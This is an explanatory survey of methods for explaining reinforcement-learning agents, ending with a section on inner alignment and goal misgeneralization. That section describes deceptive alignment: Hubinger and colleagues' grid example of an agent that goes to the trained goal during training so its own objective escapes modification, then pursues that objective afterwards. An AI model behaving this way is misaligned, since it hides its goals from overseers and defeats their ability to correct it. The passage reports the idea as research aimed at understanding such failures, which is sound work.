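In reinforcement learning, a feature's Shapley value depends on what v measures. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) shows this with a grid in which going north is always best. The Q-value of going north is 8 in the two lower cells and 9 in the two upper ones. For an agent in a lower cell, the average predicted Q-value is 8.5 if its row is unknown and 8 if its row is known. The row therefore gets a Shapley value of −0.5, although the agent would go north and receive 8 either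 way. This value explains the prediction but not the agent's behaviour or performance.

One can instead let v be the probability of the chosen action. Beechey and colleagues describe an agent at a junction where the left and right routes are equally short. The agent turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. If the sign is present half the time, knowing that it is there raises the probability of turning left from 0.5 to 1, so the sign gets a credit of 0.5 for the action. It gets no credit for performance, because neither route is better. A passenger asking why the agent turned left would want the credit for the action, while an engineer deciding which sensors the agent needs would want the credit for performance.

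Beechey and colleagues developed a way to calculate contributions to performance that accounts for how an agent may act differently when it lacks some information. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the probability of an action, the expected return and the return the agent predicts as separate quantities.

The computation required grows quickly because n features have 2ⁿ combinations. Nine features, such as the squares of a tic-tac-toe board, have 512 combinations, and 30 features have more than a billion. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) outlines how to estimate the values from a sample of combinations, but does not test how well this works. Beechey and colleagues also criticise earlier studies that applied SHAP, a popular software package, directly to agents. SHAP treats features as independent,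 so it can fill in the missing ones with values that could never occur together.

Even exact Shapley values may leave out the reason a person is looking for, such as the coin in the five-cell row. The trained agent in that example goes right from every cell, so its position has a Shapley value of zero.

### Counterfactual states

A counterfactual state shows what would have had to change for the agent to act differently. *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the current state with a minimal change that makes the policy choose a particular other action. For example, if an agent playing Space Invaders did not shoot, the user sees the real screen next to a similar one on which it would have shot.

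In an image, changing individual pixels can alter a network's decision without changing anything a person would notice, so Olson and colleagues use a generative network, which learns to produce realistic game screens. Their program starts from the internal numbers that represent the current screen, changes them until the agent prefers the other action, and generates a screen to match. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) presents a fuller version of the method. Gajcin and Dusparic also describe a later method, GANterfactual-RL, which works with any type of agent.

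With either method, users must work out which visible differences matter. The result also depends on the generative network, which may produce a screen that could not occur in the game or miss a smaller change that would have been enough.

A program can find the exact smallest change that would make the policy act differently if the state is a short list of facts instead of an image. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) defines the distance between two states as the sum of the differences in numerical facts, such as coordinates, plus 1 for each non-numerical fact that differs, such as colour. Starting from the current state, the program checks the policy's action in all states one step away, and continues outwards from those where the action stays the same. The connected states with the same action form the robustness region. The nearest states with a different action are the minimal counterfactuals.

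Elashkin and Grumberg tried this on a small game in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. With the taxi at the passenger's location, a fully trained agent picked the passenger up. The robustness region contained three states, which differed only in the destination. Moving either the taxi or the passenger changed the action, as it should. An untrained agent in the same situation drove into a wall, and its region contained nine states that had little in common. When the taxi still had to drive to the passenger, the region contained 125 states for the fully trained agent and only one for a half-trained agent that went the wrong way.

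A large region therefore does not by itself show that a decision is good. Picking up a passenger should depend on the exact situation, while driving south may be right in many situations. In the five-cell row, the region for moving right contains all four cells, and there is no counterfactual state unless the description also includes the coin's position. More generally, which change counts as smallest depends on how the user describes the state. The exact search becomes slow when regions are large, so Elashkin and Grumberg provide a shorter version that stops after finding the nearest counterfactuals.

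### Causal explanations

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains an action by its expected effects, whereas counterfactual states show only the situations in which the agent would act differently. A person first draws a graph of which variables influence which others, and labels each arrow with the action that produces the effect. While the agent trains, a separate program estimates the size of each effect from the agent's experience.

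This method was applied to a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II with four actions and nine variables. Building a supply depot increases the number of depots, which allows a larger army, which destroys more enemy units and buildings. The program explains why the agent built a depot by following the arrows from that action to the rewards and reporting the first and last links of the chain. It explains why the agent did not build barracks instead by comparing the chains for the two actions and reporting the differences. In one example, the agent had one depot, while the target number in the model was three. The program explained that building a depot was more desirable because the goal was to destroy more units and buildings.

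Madumal and colleagues tested whether their models could predict the agent's next action. The simplest version, which used linear regression, was right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II but only 56.9% for a two-legged walking robot. The method cannot accurately represent the robot's continuous movements.

They also ran a study with 120 people recruited online, divided evenly into four groups. One group saw only videos of the agent playing. Another also received explanations, based on a template from Khan and colleagues, of which variables an action was likely to increase. The other two groups received causal explanations, one short and the other detailed. Participants watched five clips and could ask why the agent had or had not taken particular actions. They then predicted its next action in eight new clips, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

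| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Short causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants scored significantly higher with the short causal explanations than with no explanation (p = 0.006) or with the relevant variables (p = 0.034). They did not score significantly higher with the detailed ones than with either. Without explanations, they scored barely more than the 8 points they would have received for answering "I don't know" every time. None of the explanations had a significant effect on trust.

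The study shows that short causal explanations help people predict what an agent will do, but not that they describe how the agent decides. A person made the graph, and the agent's network may not contain anything like it. This matters most for the stated goal of destroying enemy units. The program gives that goal because a person linked the variables for destroyed units to the reward, so an agent that had learned a different goal could receive the same explanation.

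### Reward decomposition

Designers often build a reward by adding up several parts. A self-driving car might receive separate rewards for progress, safety and comfort, but a standard agent learns only from the total. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019) train an agent to estimate a Q-value for each part. The agent still chooses the action with the highest total, but the separate values show what it expects to gain and lose.

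Suppose the car is deciding whether to brake or overtake:

| | Progress | Safety | Comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Overtake | 5 | −6 | 0 | −1 |
| Difference | −3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

Juozapaitis and colleagues call the bottom row a reward difference explanation. Braking is worse for progress by 3 but better for safety by 5 and for comfort by 1. With many kinds of reward, this list can become too long to be useful, so they also define a minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here safety is enough because 5 is more than 3. If the safety advantage were only 2.5, the explanation would have to include comfort as well. The method also reports the disadvantages that make these advantages necessary, here the loss of progress, so a short answer would be that the car braked because the gain in safety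 outweighed the lost progress.

This test is looser than Khan and colleagues' test of the same name. It uses the agent's own estimates of the disadvantages instead of assuming the worst, so the explanations are shorter. However, they show only why the agent preferred the action, which may still be bad if the estimates are wrong.

The separate Q-values also have to describe the same future. If each one is trained independently with standard Q-learning, it is calculated as though the agent will pursue only that kind of reward from the next step onwards. The progress value for braking might then include the benefit of overtaking a moment later, even if the car would never overtake. Juozapaitis and colleagues found an example in a grid containing gold and treasure. An agent trained in this way stopped just below the treasure and kept walking into a wall, because collecting the treasure would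 have ended the episode and the agent's gold estimate included gold that it could supposedly still collect.

They solve this by updating every part according to the same next action:

Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)]

Here c is one kind of reward, and a⁺ is the action with the highest total Q-value in the next state. They prove that, under the usual conditions for Q-learning, the parts converge to the correct values when the agent stores them in a table. A version with neural networks also came very close to the correct values in the grid.

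When an agent chooses its actions by adding up these Q-values, the explanation uses the same numbers as the decision, which makes it more faithful than a causal graph drawn by a person. The explanation is less closely tied to the decision in agents that use value estimates only during training. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends the method to many of these agents to help developers find out why training fails.

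Reward decomposition doesn't explain where the estimates come from. If overtaking has a safety value of −6, the reason could be an oncoming lorry or a wet road, and the driver can't tell which. Saulières lists several studies that combine reward decomposition with other kinds of explanation. The safety value also doesn't show when the danger would arise. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and Inam, 2025) addresses timing by explaining an action through the sequence of outcomes the agent can expect after it.

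Milani and colleagues note that people need to take further steps before they can act on explanations based on rewards. If the car brakes too often, for instance, the numbers may show that safety has the most influence on its decisions, but not whether the safety reward is too large or the car overestimates the danger. The designers also choose the categories, so the explanation can describe the agent's priorities only in terms of rewards they thought to include.

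## Explanations of a whole policy, a recurring behaviour or the training

A safety inspector who knows why a car braked once still doesn't know how it will behave on other roads. She could collect explanations of thousands of single actions, but she would have to find the pattern in them herself. Methods for explaining a whole policy are meant to show her the pattern directly, most often by converting the policy into a form she can read.

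### Copying a network into a decision tree

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a widely used method for copying a network's policy into a decision tree. The goal was policies that a computer could prove safe. A tree suits this purpose because every path through it is a list of simple comparisons.

VIPER starts with a trained network and its Q-values, and repeats four steps:

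1. Run a policy and record the states it reaches. The first round runs the network, and each later round runs the latest tree.
2. Label each recorded state with the action the network would take there, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from these data, picking a state more often if a bad action there would cost more.
4. Fit a decision tree to the training set, using a standard algorithm for labelled examples.

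After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that did best in testing. It runs both the network and the trees because a tree's mistakes can lead to states that the network never visits, and the tree needs to learn what to do there.

The weight in step 3 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

which is the value of following the network from state s minus the Q-value of the worst action. In the five-cell row, the weight is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 in cell 4 and 0.729 − 0.6561 = 0.0729 in cell 1. VIPER would therefore draw a record of cell 4 about 2.6 times as often as a record of cell 1. If a network outputs only action probabilities, VIPER uses their logarithms in place of Q-values. The weight then reflects how firmly the network rejects an action, which may differ from what the action would cost.

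| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

Each node is either a question or a final action, so the tree for the pole has one question and two actions. In the first three tasks, the rewards are the highest possible. An older method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are not the smallest possible either. Playing Pong perfectly also takes many more nodes than playing it almost perfectly. A VIPER tree with 127 nodes scored 20 out of 21.

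### When the tree misdescribes the network

In simplified Pong, the tree and the network both got a perfect reward over 50 games. Bastani and colleagues then used a solver to check every starting position in the upper half of the screen, and it found one from which the tree could lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The original network didn't make this mistake, so somebody who used the tree to explain the network would have predicted a failure that doesn't happen.

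Bastani and colleagues fixed the tree by adding a question at the top that led to a safer action in those states. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. The proof doesn't cover the network, which may have faults of its own that nobody can find in the same way. This gap doesn't matter to an owner who replaces the network with the tree, because the tree now makes the decisions, but it matters a great deal to one who keeps the network and reads the tree to understand it.

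The tree and the network may receive different information. In Atari Pong, the network took images as input, while the tree took a short list of numbers describing the ball and the player's own paddle. The list left out the opponent's paddle, so the tree could not have revealed whether the network relied on it, as some Pong agents do.

Equal rewards are weak evidence that two policies make the same decisions. In a simplified version of an example from Bastani and colleagues, a long row has a prize of 98.5 at its right end and a prize of 99 below a cell near its left end. The best policy goes left until it reaches that cell, then moves down. A copy that always goes left agrees with it at every step except the turn, but gets nothing. A copy that always goes right gets 98.5, even though it disagrees with the best policy almost everywhere. Bastani and colleagues use the example to show that how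 much reward a copy's errors lose matters more than how many errors it makes. That is true for a controller, but the copy that goes right would be a bad explanation of the best policy.

### Policies that are readable from the start

Training a readable policy directly avoids this mismatch. The works in Saulières's survey that do this include 12 that learn rules, 10 that learn decision trees, 4 that learn equations and 3 that learn programs.

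Decision trees are difficult to train with the method used for neural networks, which makes many small adjustments, each in the direction that improves the result. A small change to a threshold in a tree usually has no effect, because every answer is still the same yes or no, so training has no direction to follow. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) presents a method called SYMPOL that gets round this. The tree gives strict yes-or-no answers when it acts, but the training calculation treats those answers as if they changed gradually.

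One of their trees drives a car that is too weak to climb straight out of a valley. Its main rule is to accelerate in whichever direction the car is already moving, which builds up speed until the car reaches the top. Anyone can read this rule, but the reader needs to know some physics to see why it works. Another tree showed that an agent had learned to follow a wall instead of seeking its goal.

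*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) repeats the claim that SYMPOL involves no information loss. This means that the tree a person reads is the same tree that training produced, not that it performs as well as a network. SYMPOL also uses an ordinary neural network as a critic during training, so a person can read what the agent does from the tree but can't read the value estimates that shaped it.

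A policy can also be a short program. Bastani and colleagues report that programs from one early method did worse than neural networks even at balancing a pole. Marton and colleagues describe a newer method that copies a network into programs that people can edit.

Concept bottlenecks let people read the inputs to an agent's decision. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that first turn the screen into a list of objects with properties such as position and colour. Functions chosen by people then calculate relations, such as the distance between the ball and the paddle, and the agent picks an action using only these properties and relations. A user can delete a concept that the agent shouldn't use and retrain the agent.

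These agents are only partly readable from the start, because a small neural network first learns to choose the actions and the method then copies it into a decision tree. This copying can go wrong in the same way as VIPER's. The user can at least be sure that the choice depends only on the listed concepts.

### What readability costs

Many researchers assume that a readable policy will perform worse than a network. Marton and colleagues compared the two on five control tasks, and their results partly supported and partly contradicted this assumption. The copied trees in the table come from a simplified version of VIPER that performs about as well as the original when the trees are small. Higher numbers are better, including among the negative ones.

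| Task | Neural network | Tree copied from a network | Tree trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 476 | 500 |
| Swinging up a two-part arm | −72 | −75 | −80 |
| Driving out of a valley | 95 | 96 | 94 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | −191 | −854 | −323 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 241 | −150 | −57 |

The copied trees had 292 nodes on average, and the trees trained directly had about 50. In the first three tasks, using a readable tree sacrificed little or no performance. In the spacecraft task, neither kind of tree performed nearly as well as the network. Trees did better in small grid worlds, where the agent has to distinguish objects instead of calculating with speeds and angles. In one grid with a gap in a wall of lava, the directly trained tree averaged 0.953 and the network 0.760.

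Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, prove that for mazes with rectangular obstacles, some decision tree is both optimal and shallow. With k obstacles in d dimensions, its depth is at most of the order of

log k + 2ᵈ

The proof for a flat maze divides the maze into rectangles by extending the edges of every obstacle into lines across the whole maze and adding two lines through the goal. Each rectangle is either entirely open or entirely blocked, so an agent can move freely within an open one. Mansour and colleagues show that some shortest route always leaves a rectangle at a corner. The tree therefore finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the possibilities, then compares at most four corners. For each corner, it adds the distances from the agent to the corner and from the corner to the goal,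 and it picks the corner with the smallest total.

A shallow tree can still be very large. With 100 obstacles, there can be 201 lines in each direction and about 40,000 rectangles. The tree would need only about 20 questions to reach a decision, but it would have tens of thousands of branches, so a person could follow one decision but not take in the whole policy. The tree also doesn't show the separate calculation that gives the distances from the corners to the goal. Somebody who asks why one corner is better than another would get two totals, which are not much more helpful than two Q-values. The bound grows quickly with the number of dimensions, since 2ᵈ is 4 for a flat maze but 1,024 for a problem with ten dimensions.

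The theorem disproves the claim that the best policy must always be opaque. For harder tasks, researchers dispute whether a good readable policy exists. Mansour and colleagues say that nobody had found one for Go, chess or Atari, but that one might still exist. Bastani and colleagues discuss the view that networks do better because they are easier to train, not because they can represent better policies. If this is right, better training methods for trees should narrow the gap. SYMPOL is some evidence for this view, since its trees beat much larger copied trees on the pendulum and the spacecraft.

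Delfosse and colleagues have since reported scores similar to or better than those of ordinary deep agents on nine Atari games. However, a separate tool supplied the list of objects, so the agents did not have to recognise anything in the image. A tree can also score competitively and still be too large to read. On present evidence, it is easier to make a policy both readable and effective when a task has a few meaningful inputs and a simple strategy than when good control depends on combining many continuous measurements. The half-cheetah tree is an example of the harder case, as it has almost 10,000 nodes and still scores slightly less than the network.

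### Summaries of what the agent does

A person can also learn about a policy by watching the agent, but most of the footage will be uneventful. HIGHLIGHTS, a method that Amir and Amir published in 2018, picks out short clips. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the formula for a state's importance:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

The program records the agent and keeps a fixed number of clips. When the agent reaches a state more important than the least important one in the collection, the program replaces that state's clip with one showing the new state and the moments around it. The most important states often look alike, so a second version compares each new state with the most similar one in the collection. This keeps some less important clips so that the collection is more varied.

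Amir and Amir tested the method on three Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training. According to *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people who watched the clips judged the agents' relative skill correctly, and clips chosen by this method worked better than clips chosen in other ways.

For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, I(s) equals VIPER's weight, but VIPER and HIGHLIGHTS leave out different things. VIPER produces a rule for every state, but gives less weight to states where mistakes lose little reward, so the tree is more likely to be wrong about the agent there. VIPER also discards the Q-values and the order of events. HIGHLIGHTS shows what the agent did, but leaves out nearly all the states and gives no rule for predicting what the agent will do in them. In the five-cell row, VIPER would produce "always move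 right", while a one-clip summary would show the agent stepping from cell 4 onto the coin.

The gap between the best and worst actions can also be a poor guide to which states are worth showing. If one of six actions is disastrous and the other five are equally good, the state counts as important, even though the agent's choice among the five reveals little. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the important states in Pac-Man were right next to food or fairly close to a ghost, and noted that these are not necessarily states an agent should aim for. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that two agents that act alike in important states can also get similar summaries when one is far better overall.

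Both methods also rely on estimates, which come from the agent in HIGHLIGHTS and from the network being copied in VIPER. If the agent wrongly treats a dangerous state as harmless, the gap in that state will be small, and HIGHLIGHTS will probably leave out the state that a safety inspector most needs to see.

### A recurring behaviour

Some faults can't be seen in any single action and are hard to find in a description of the whole policy. *BXRL*, by Rachum and colleagues, gives the example of a music service that works well except that it plays the same song, "The Final Countdown", for 10% of requests. The song is a reasonable choice each time, but the service chooses it too often.

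They define a behaviour measure as any function that takes a policy and returns a number:

m: Π → ℝ

Here Π is the set of possible policies and ℝ is the real numbers. A larger number means that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For tailgating, they collect situations in which the car is close to the vehicle ahead, and average the probability that the agent will not slow down:

m(π) = average of [1 − π(slower | o)]

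where o is what the agent observes in each situation. Suppose the agent slows down with probability 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three such situations. The measure is then the average of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, which is 0.4.

An engineer can calculate this number without running the agent, because it depends only on the agent's action probabilities in situations collected beforehand. The engineer can also calculate how a slight change in any one of the network's parameters would change the number.

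The choice of situations and actions strongly affects the score. The tailgating measure counts every action except slowing down, so a car that changes lanes to keep its distance would score as a tailgater. Rachum and colleagues give a similar example with overtaking. If the measure counts lane changes made 20 metres behind another car, an agent that changes lanes at 10 metres will get a misleadingly low score.

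*BXRL* proposes a way to formulate questions about behaviour but does not implement a method for answering them. Rachum and colleagues do measure one behaviour, steering or accelerating into a collision, as an agent learns to drive a simulated car. The agent first learned to avoid crashes by slowing down and staying in the right-hand lane. Later it sped up and crashed more often. Rachum and colleagues attribute this to the rewards, because the gain from speed outweighed the loss from extra crashes. They worked this out themselves and leave it to others to build methods that could do the same automatically.

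### Tracing behaviour to training data

One of the methods they want to adapt looks for the training experiences behind an action. Hu and colleagues developed it in 2025 for a common training algorithm called PPO, which alternates between collecting a batch of experience and updating the network. For each record i in a batch, the method calculates an influence score:

Iᵢ = ∇f · ∇Lᵢ

The first term, ∇f, lists how much each parameter of the network affects the quantity being explained, such as the logarithm of the probability of turning left in a certain state. The second, ∇Lᵢ, lists how record i pushes each parameter during training. The method multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. If a network had two parameters, with effects of 2 and −1, and a record pushed them by 3 and 1, the score would be 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The record made the action more likely if the score is positive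 and less likely if it is negative.

Hu and colleagues also use the expected return as f. This identifies records that worsen the agent's performance, and removing them can speed up training. Rachum and colleagues propose a behaviour measure instead, which would identify, for example, the experiences that encouraged tailgating. Developers could then see when in training the habit arose and what those experiences had in common.

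The scores cover only one update at a time. An experience that makes the agent more adventurous may lead it to collect very different data in later rounds, but the scores don't include this effect. A score also doesn't show what the agent would have learned without the record, because later training might have produced the same habit anyway. The formula assumes a simpler way of updating the network than most PPO programs use. A high score is therefore a reason to retrain without certain records, but it can't replace that experiment.

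### Explanations in words

Language models can describe a policy fluently, but the description may be wrong. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) limits the language model to interpreting the user's question. If someone asks when the agent will brake, the model turns the question into a database query that retrieves the recorded states in which the agent braked.

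Ordinary programs carry out the remaining steps. One converts each measurement into a level such as "low" or "high", and another groups similar states and keeps the conditions that most states in each group share. A template then turns these conditions into a sentence such as "speed is high AND distance is low". Terra and colleagues also tried three language models for this last step, but the models left out some of the information and made mistakes in presenting the rest.

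To check the text, they convert it back into rules that choose an action in any state. They count the conditions in the explanation, the conditions that appear under more than one action, and the recorded states that no condition covers. They also test how often the rules choose the same action as the agent, and how well the rules perform when used in place of the agent. Their method improves on Hayes and Shah's earlier system, which could give the same condition for two different actions and became very slow with many conditions. The rules performed satisfactorily on some tasks but not all.

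These tests can show that a sentence misdescribes the agent's behaviour, which a reader couldn't tell from how sensible it sounds, but they can't establish that the agent acts for the reason given. If speed and engine noise always rise together in the recorded data, a rule about speed will match the agent's choices even if the agent responds only to the noise. Readers may well still assume that the sentence gives the cause of the behaviour, and Terra and colleagues cite research in which explanations in words led people to rely on AI too much.

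## What inner alignment means

In the five-cell row, the trained agent's goal could be either to reach the coin or to go right. The agent with the table can't treat these as different goals, because its only input is the cell it is in. Suppose instead that the agent is a neural network that receives a picture of the row, including the coin. While the coin is in cell 5, both goals produce the same moves and the same return, 0.81 from cell 2. If the coin is moved to cell 1, an agent that starts in cell 2 and goes to the coin earns 1 on its first move, while one that goes right earns 0.

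If the coin is always in cell 5 during training, training doesn't favor one goal over the other. Inner alignment is agreement between the goal the network learns and the objective the designers trained it on.

Outer alignment is agreement between that objective and what the designers want. Suppose they want the agent to bring the coin back to cell 2 but reward it for reaching the coin. An agent that reaches the coin and stops there earns the full reward without bringing it back. This is an outer alignment failure, and the designers need to correct the reward function. When the coin is in cell 1 and the agent goes right, the reward function correctly gives it 0, so the fault is in what the agent learned.

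### Learned optimizers

The best-known definition of inner alignment is narrower than this. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) applies the term only to agents that contain an optimizer, which is a system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A chess program that compares possible continuations is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but the person who designed it did the searching, so it is not an optimizer.

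Training is an optimizer too, since it searches for network parameters that score well. Hubinger and colleagues call training the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective, which in reinforcement learning is usually the expected return. If training produces a network that does its own search, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and its criterion the mesa-objective. Plainer terms are learned optimizer and learned objective. In the strict sense, inner alignment means that the learned objective agrees with the base objective.

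Designers write the base objective or train a model of it, but they can't set the learned objective directly. If we assume that the learned optimizer always finds the best policy for its own objective, the relationship is

θ* = argmax E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax O_learned(π | θ)

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and π_θ for the policy they produce. Training chooses the parameters by how well the policy scores on the base objective, and never scores the learned objective itself. Two policies with different learned objectives therefore get the same score if they behave the same way in training.

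Whether training will produce an optimizer at all depends partly on the task. A few fixed rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, but chess has so many positions that a general method of search is more useful than a list of rules. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Training has a total effort P to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Building a network that can do an amount x of searching for itself costs f(x), and the rest of the effort goes into tuning the policy for each kind of situation. The total effort applied to each one is then

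(P − f(x)) / N + x

If f(x) were x², for example, the best value of x would be N/2, provided P is large enough. The network would do 2 units of searching with four kinds of situation and 5 units with ten. More varied training therefore favours learned optimizers. This is hard to check in a real network, partly because "optimizer" has no general and precise definition.

### Why the objectives can agree in training and differ later

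Hubinger and colleagues call a learned optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but differs from it in some other situations. They distinguish several ways this can happen, mostly using a cleaning robot as an example.

| Kind of agreement | Why the agent does well in training | What can go wrong later |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | The robot's goal is to sweep dusty floors, which also cleans them | It scatters the dust so that it can sweep again |
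| Means to an end | Its goal is to collect dust, and cleaning the floor is the easiest way | It vacuums the soil out of a potted plant |
| Approximation | The network represents the base objective closely but not exactly | The errors matter in an unfamiliar situation |
| Lucky mistake | Its goal is to reduce the amount of stuff in existence, and it wrongly treats dirt as destroyed once cleaned up | It corrects the mistake and stops cleaning |

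The first two are forms of proxy alignment, in which the agent pursues something that correlates with the base objective in training. Proxies may be common because they are often easier to pursue. For example, an agent that goes right in the five-cell row does not have to find the coin. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to human evolution, which selected for spreading genes but produced people who care about things like food and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

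Training can fail to rule out a proxy even when the training data contain enough information to do so. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, not the button. But an agent that maximizes button presses behaves exactly like one that maximizes lamplight, so training doesn't select for one over the other.

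### Deceptive alignment

In deceptive alignment, a learned optimizer behaves well in training because doing so protects its own, different objective from being changed. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent on a three-by-three grid. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the agent's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes. Training can change the agent only after each of the first two episodes. If the agent goes to B in the first episode, training changes its objective to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two, training leaves its objective unchanged, and it can reach B in the remaining three. An agent that knows this can therefore reach B more often by going to A during training.

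Deceptive alignment requires three conditions. The agent's objective must extend beyond a single parameter update. The agent must have some model of the base objective and of the fact that training selects for it. It must also expect the threat of being changed to end. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues presented deceptive alignment as a hypothetical risk from more advanced systems.

More training may not remove inner misalignment. The network could learn an accurate model of the base objective and use it to predict which behaviour training will not change, without adopting that objective. An agent that has only learned to go right will reveal this as soon as someone moves the coin during training, but a deceptively aligned agent would go to the coin wherever it was placed, for as long as the agent expected training to continue.

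### CoinRun

The best-known experiment on wrongly learned goals closely resembles the five-cell row. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin, which also ends the episode. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so they couldn't succeed by memorizing a route.

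The researchers then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles and got to the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. If the agent had fallen into pits or become stuck, its skills would have failed instead.

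An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that only moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and observers saw the agent run past the coin.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall or just going right. The two amount to the same thing in training, so the researchers made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. They also examined the critic, the part of the network that estimates values during training. Across 950 images, its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin's presence made no discernible difference.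 In a typical run through the permeable wall, its estimate was highest just before the agent passed through. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

A proxy that matches the reward imperfectly can also mislead an agent. In another game, an agent used keys to open chests and received a reward for each chest. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the on-screen inventory.

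### Misgeneralization without an optimizer

None of these agents needs to contain an optimizer. A network could play CoinRun with fixed responses such as "run right" and "jump at a gap", without comparing plans. Langosco and colleagues say that their experiments do not demonstrate learned optimizers. In this respect, goal misgeneralization is broader than inner misalignment in the strict sense, because it depends on the agent's behavior, not on how the network produces it.

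Their formal definition instead depends on whether the behaviour looks goal-directed. It compares how probable a path is under a mixture of agents pursuing various rewards with how probable it is under a mixture of simple rules that react to the immediate surroundings. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low but its path is more probable under the mixture of agents. On a small grid, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that paths to the goal's old position came from a goal-directed agent, and 0.067 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun the researchers watched the agent and tested possible goals.

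Inner misalignment can also occur without goal misgeneralization. A deceptively aligned agent has the wrong objective, but it doesn't meet this definition of goal misgeneralization until its reward falls.

### Disagreement over the term

Many researchers use "inner misalignment" more loosely than Hubinger and colleagues do. Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher, sets out several definitions in *Outer vs inner misalignment*. The simplest covers agents that behave competently but undesirably in a new environment. The failure is outer if the original reward function would give the behaviour a high reward, and inner if it would give a low one. By this definition the CoinRun agent's failure is inner, whatever its network contains. The definition becomes harder to apply when the new environment is very different, because there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward function to it.

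Ngo therefore also suggests classifying failures by their cause. A failure is outer if it comes mainly from incorrect training rewards, and inner if it comes mainly from the way the network tends to generalize. One could measure this by how much the rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. The CoinRun agent's failure probably still counts as inner, since every reward it received was correct. But its designers could have prevented it easily by moving some of the coins, which would have changed the levels but not the reward function.

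Ngo mainly defines goals as the network's internal representations of outcomes that correlate strongly with the agent's estimates of value. Misaligned goals are a failure of inner alignment to the extent that different training rewards could not have prevented them. An agent with no such representations has no goals, so it is neither aligned nor misaligned. CoinRun is an awkward case because the critic's estimates suggest that the goal is the wall, but the agent runs straight through it.

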